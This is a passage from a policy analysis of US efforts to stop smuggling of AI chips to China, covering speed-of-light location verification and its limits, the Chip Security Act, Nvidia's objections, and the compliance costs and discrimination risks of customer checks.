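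One compromise is to presume the seller at fault unless it can show that it made proper checks. BIS did something similar to chip factories in January 2025, when it told them to presume that a modern processor is a controlled chip. That worked reasonably well in theory because there are so few factories. Thousands of resellers would need clear instructions about what counts as a proper check, but CSIS reported in September 2026 that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties were rising.

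### Making chips prove where they are

Customer checks mostly end once the sale is made, but a location check could continue for as long as the chip is running. Most researchers favour a method that relies on the fact that a signal cannot travel faster than light. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The landmark measures how long this exchange takes.

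Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the greatest possible distance as

D = 200 × T,

where D is in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. A round trip of 2 milliseconds is 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the route adds delay.

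| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so if the chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or mainland China. BIS doesn't need to know which building it is in. GPS would be far more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with equipment costing about $200.

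#### What the delay cannot show

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because messages can take indirect routes. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 kilometres. A chip in Penang on a badly connected network can look as if it might be in China. Calculating the maximum distance from the speed of light in a vacuum gives a limit that is physically impossible to beat, but in IAPS's experiments this stricter test might have failed to clear more than half of the chips that were where they should be.

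Someone can also slow the replies on purpose. In one study that IAPS describes, attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. The remedy is to treat a chip as unverified if its reply misses a fixed deadline. Making a distant chip look close is harder, because the owner needs a faster route than the public internet, such as leased private fibre, and even then the signal can't travel faster than light. Anyone who extracted the chip's key or took control of a landmark could get around that limit.

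Location checks are also harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that replied to a landmark there within 2 milliseconds could be on either side of the border. BIS would need several landmarks or a much shorter deadline.

The check also works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. A smuggler can divert a server while it is still in its crate, and the new owner can keep it off the internet. A missing response can be a sign of diversion, but chips also go offline for legitimate reasons. If BIS tracked three million chips and 2 per cent were in storage or under repair at any time, 60,000 would fail to respond without anyone having broken the law. A chip in Johor rented by a company in Beijing would pass every test, because it is where it should be.

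CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concluded that location checks would give BIS leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also concluded that the checks' shortcomings had received too little attention. It recommended sending inspectors to follow up suspicious results and having an independent organisation run the landmarks, because a chip designer has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own customers.

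Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the higher figure is about $2 for each of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Inspectors and a register of who owns each chip would add much more.

One low-tech proposal is for BIS to pick chip serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. But embassy staff would have to be able to recognise fakes, and CSET considers signal-delay checks more robust than inspections by mail.

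#### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to comply: signal-delay checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves.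 The department could therefore carry out the law without tracking every chip.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that a buyer who knows the date of a "periodic" audit can prepare for it. The Super Micro indictment describes elaborate preparation. Besides the dummy servers, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

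On 8 December 2026, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote, and the act was not yet law on 9 December. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

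#### Nvidia's objection and Beijing's questions

Under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," Nvidia argues that any built-in means of controlling a chip from outside is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will eventually find. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) recounts that critics of location checks cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for encrypted telephones to which the government would hold spare keys. A researcher found a way around its safeguards in 1994, and the plan failed.

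The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for a check that only measures delay. The Clipper Chip would have let officials read private conversations, whereas the delay between a landmark and a chip shows roughly how far away the chip is and nothing about the data on it. Supporters also say the act rules out kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, from the AI safety lobbying group CAIS Action Fund, says that the act "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which does not forbid one.

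Nvidia also has some reason to fear later legislation. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the act, plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which the system would verify before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Unlike a location check, a licence requirement could disable a chip.

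China's internet regulator raised the same fear when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, though it published no evidence of a backdoor. The episode supports Nvidia's warning about trust, because a bill that Congress had not passed was enough to cast doubt on a chip already on sale. It is weaker evidence that dropping the bill would have saved those sales, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips anyway.

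The industry's claim that tracking may not work has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

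Nvidia has built something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. The software is optional, so a smuggler has no reason to install it. On 2 December 2026 Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. If so, Nvidia and Congress now disagree mainly about who sets the terms of tracking.

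### The cost to everyone else

Customer checks would burden lawful buyers more than signal-delay checks would. If a thorough investigation costs $20,000, it adds almost 7 per cent to the price of a single $300,000 server, but only about 0.02 per cent to an order for 300. Small companies and universities would pay the most relative to the size of their orders, although they are the least likely to be hiding a large cluster. Exempting small orders would spare them, but smugglers could then split their purchases into small orders.

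Partner countries may object to American surveillance of equipment that their companies own. Supporters of location checks reply that broader export restrictions would be worse. CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were, and IAPS hopes that checks would reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. Both benefits depend on BIS relaxing its rules for buyers who accept tracking. In November 2026 it exempted American-owned buyers in the five new countries from the licence requirement, but it offered local companies no equivalent exemption in return for tracking.

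Industry groups warn that burdensome rules will send customers to Huawei. This danger is limited in 2026 because Huawei makes too few chips to supply many foreign buyers, but it will grow if Huawei solves its memory shortage. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that foreign governments might come to distrust tracked chips, in which case tracking would drive away the customers it was meant to reassure.

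Some companies do support the Chip Security Act. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that it has the backing of firms that track shipments of sensitive technology. These firms would presumably hope to sell their services. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the act a practical solution.

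#### Discretion and suspicion

Phrases such as "feasible and appropriate" leave much to officials' judgment. A company cannot know in advance whether its precautions will satisfy them, and an official who dislikes a company can always ask for more. But precise rules let a company design a product that falls just outside them, as Nvidia did with the A800. Officials could give honest companies some protection, without showing smugglers exactly how to evade the rules, by publishing examples of acceptable checks and keeping the power to act against obvious evasion.

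Vague duties can also lead sellers to suspect customers because of their background. A distributor facing heavy penalties might turn away a customer with a Chinese name because that is cheaper than investigating. Something similar has happened in hiring. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance procedures discriminated against workers who were not US citizens.

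Investigators make such mistakes too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has represented Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist whom the FBI arrested in 2015 for allegedly sharing restricted technology with China. Prosecutors dropped the case within months, after experts explained that Xi had been discussing a different device. The ACLU and Asian American groups later opposed the China Initiative. This history supports using red flags based on conduct, such as an unexplained payment or a missing power contract, and having a technical expert review the evidence before agents arrest anyone.

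#### Selling what smugglers go to prison for

Both parties in Congress want stricter enforcement, but they disagree about the government's part in the problem. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to know why the government let Huang sell to China.

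The government can license some chip exports and prosecute others without contradicting itself, just as states sell hunting licences and prosecute poachers. But a hunting licence limits how many animals people take, while a payment to the Treasury does not reduce the military risk that BIS cited. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

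Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the government "cares about restricting China's chip access". Congress may soon limit the president's freedom to allow that access. The same defence bill contains the AI Overwatch Act. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would let Congress review and block sales of powerful chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.
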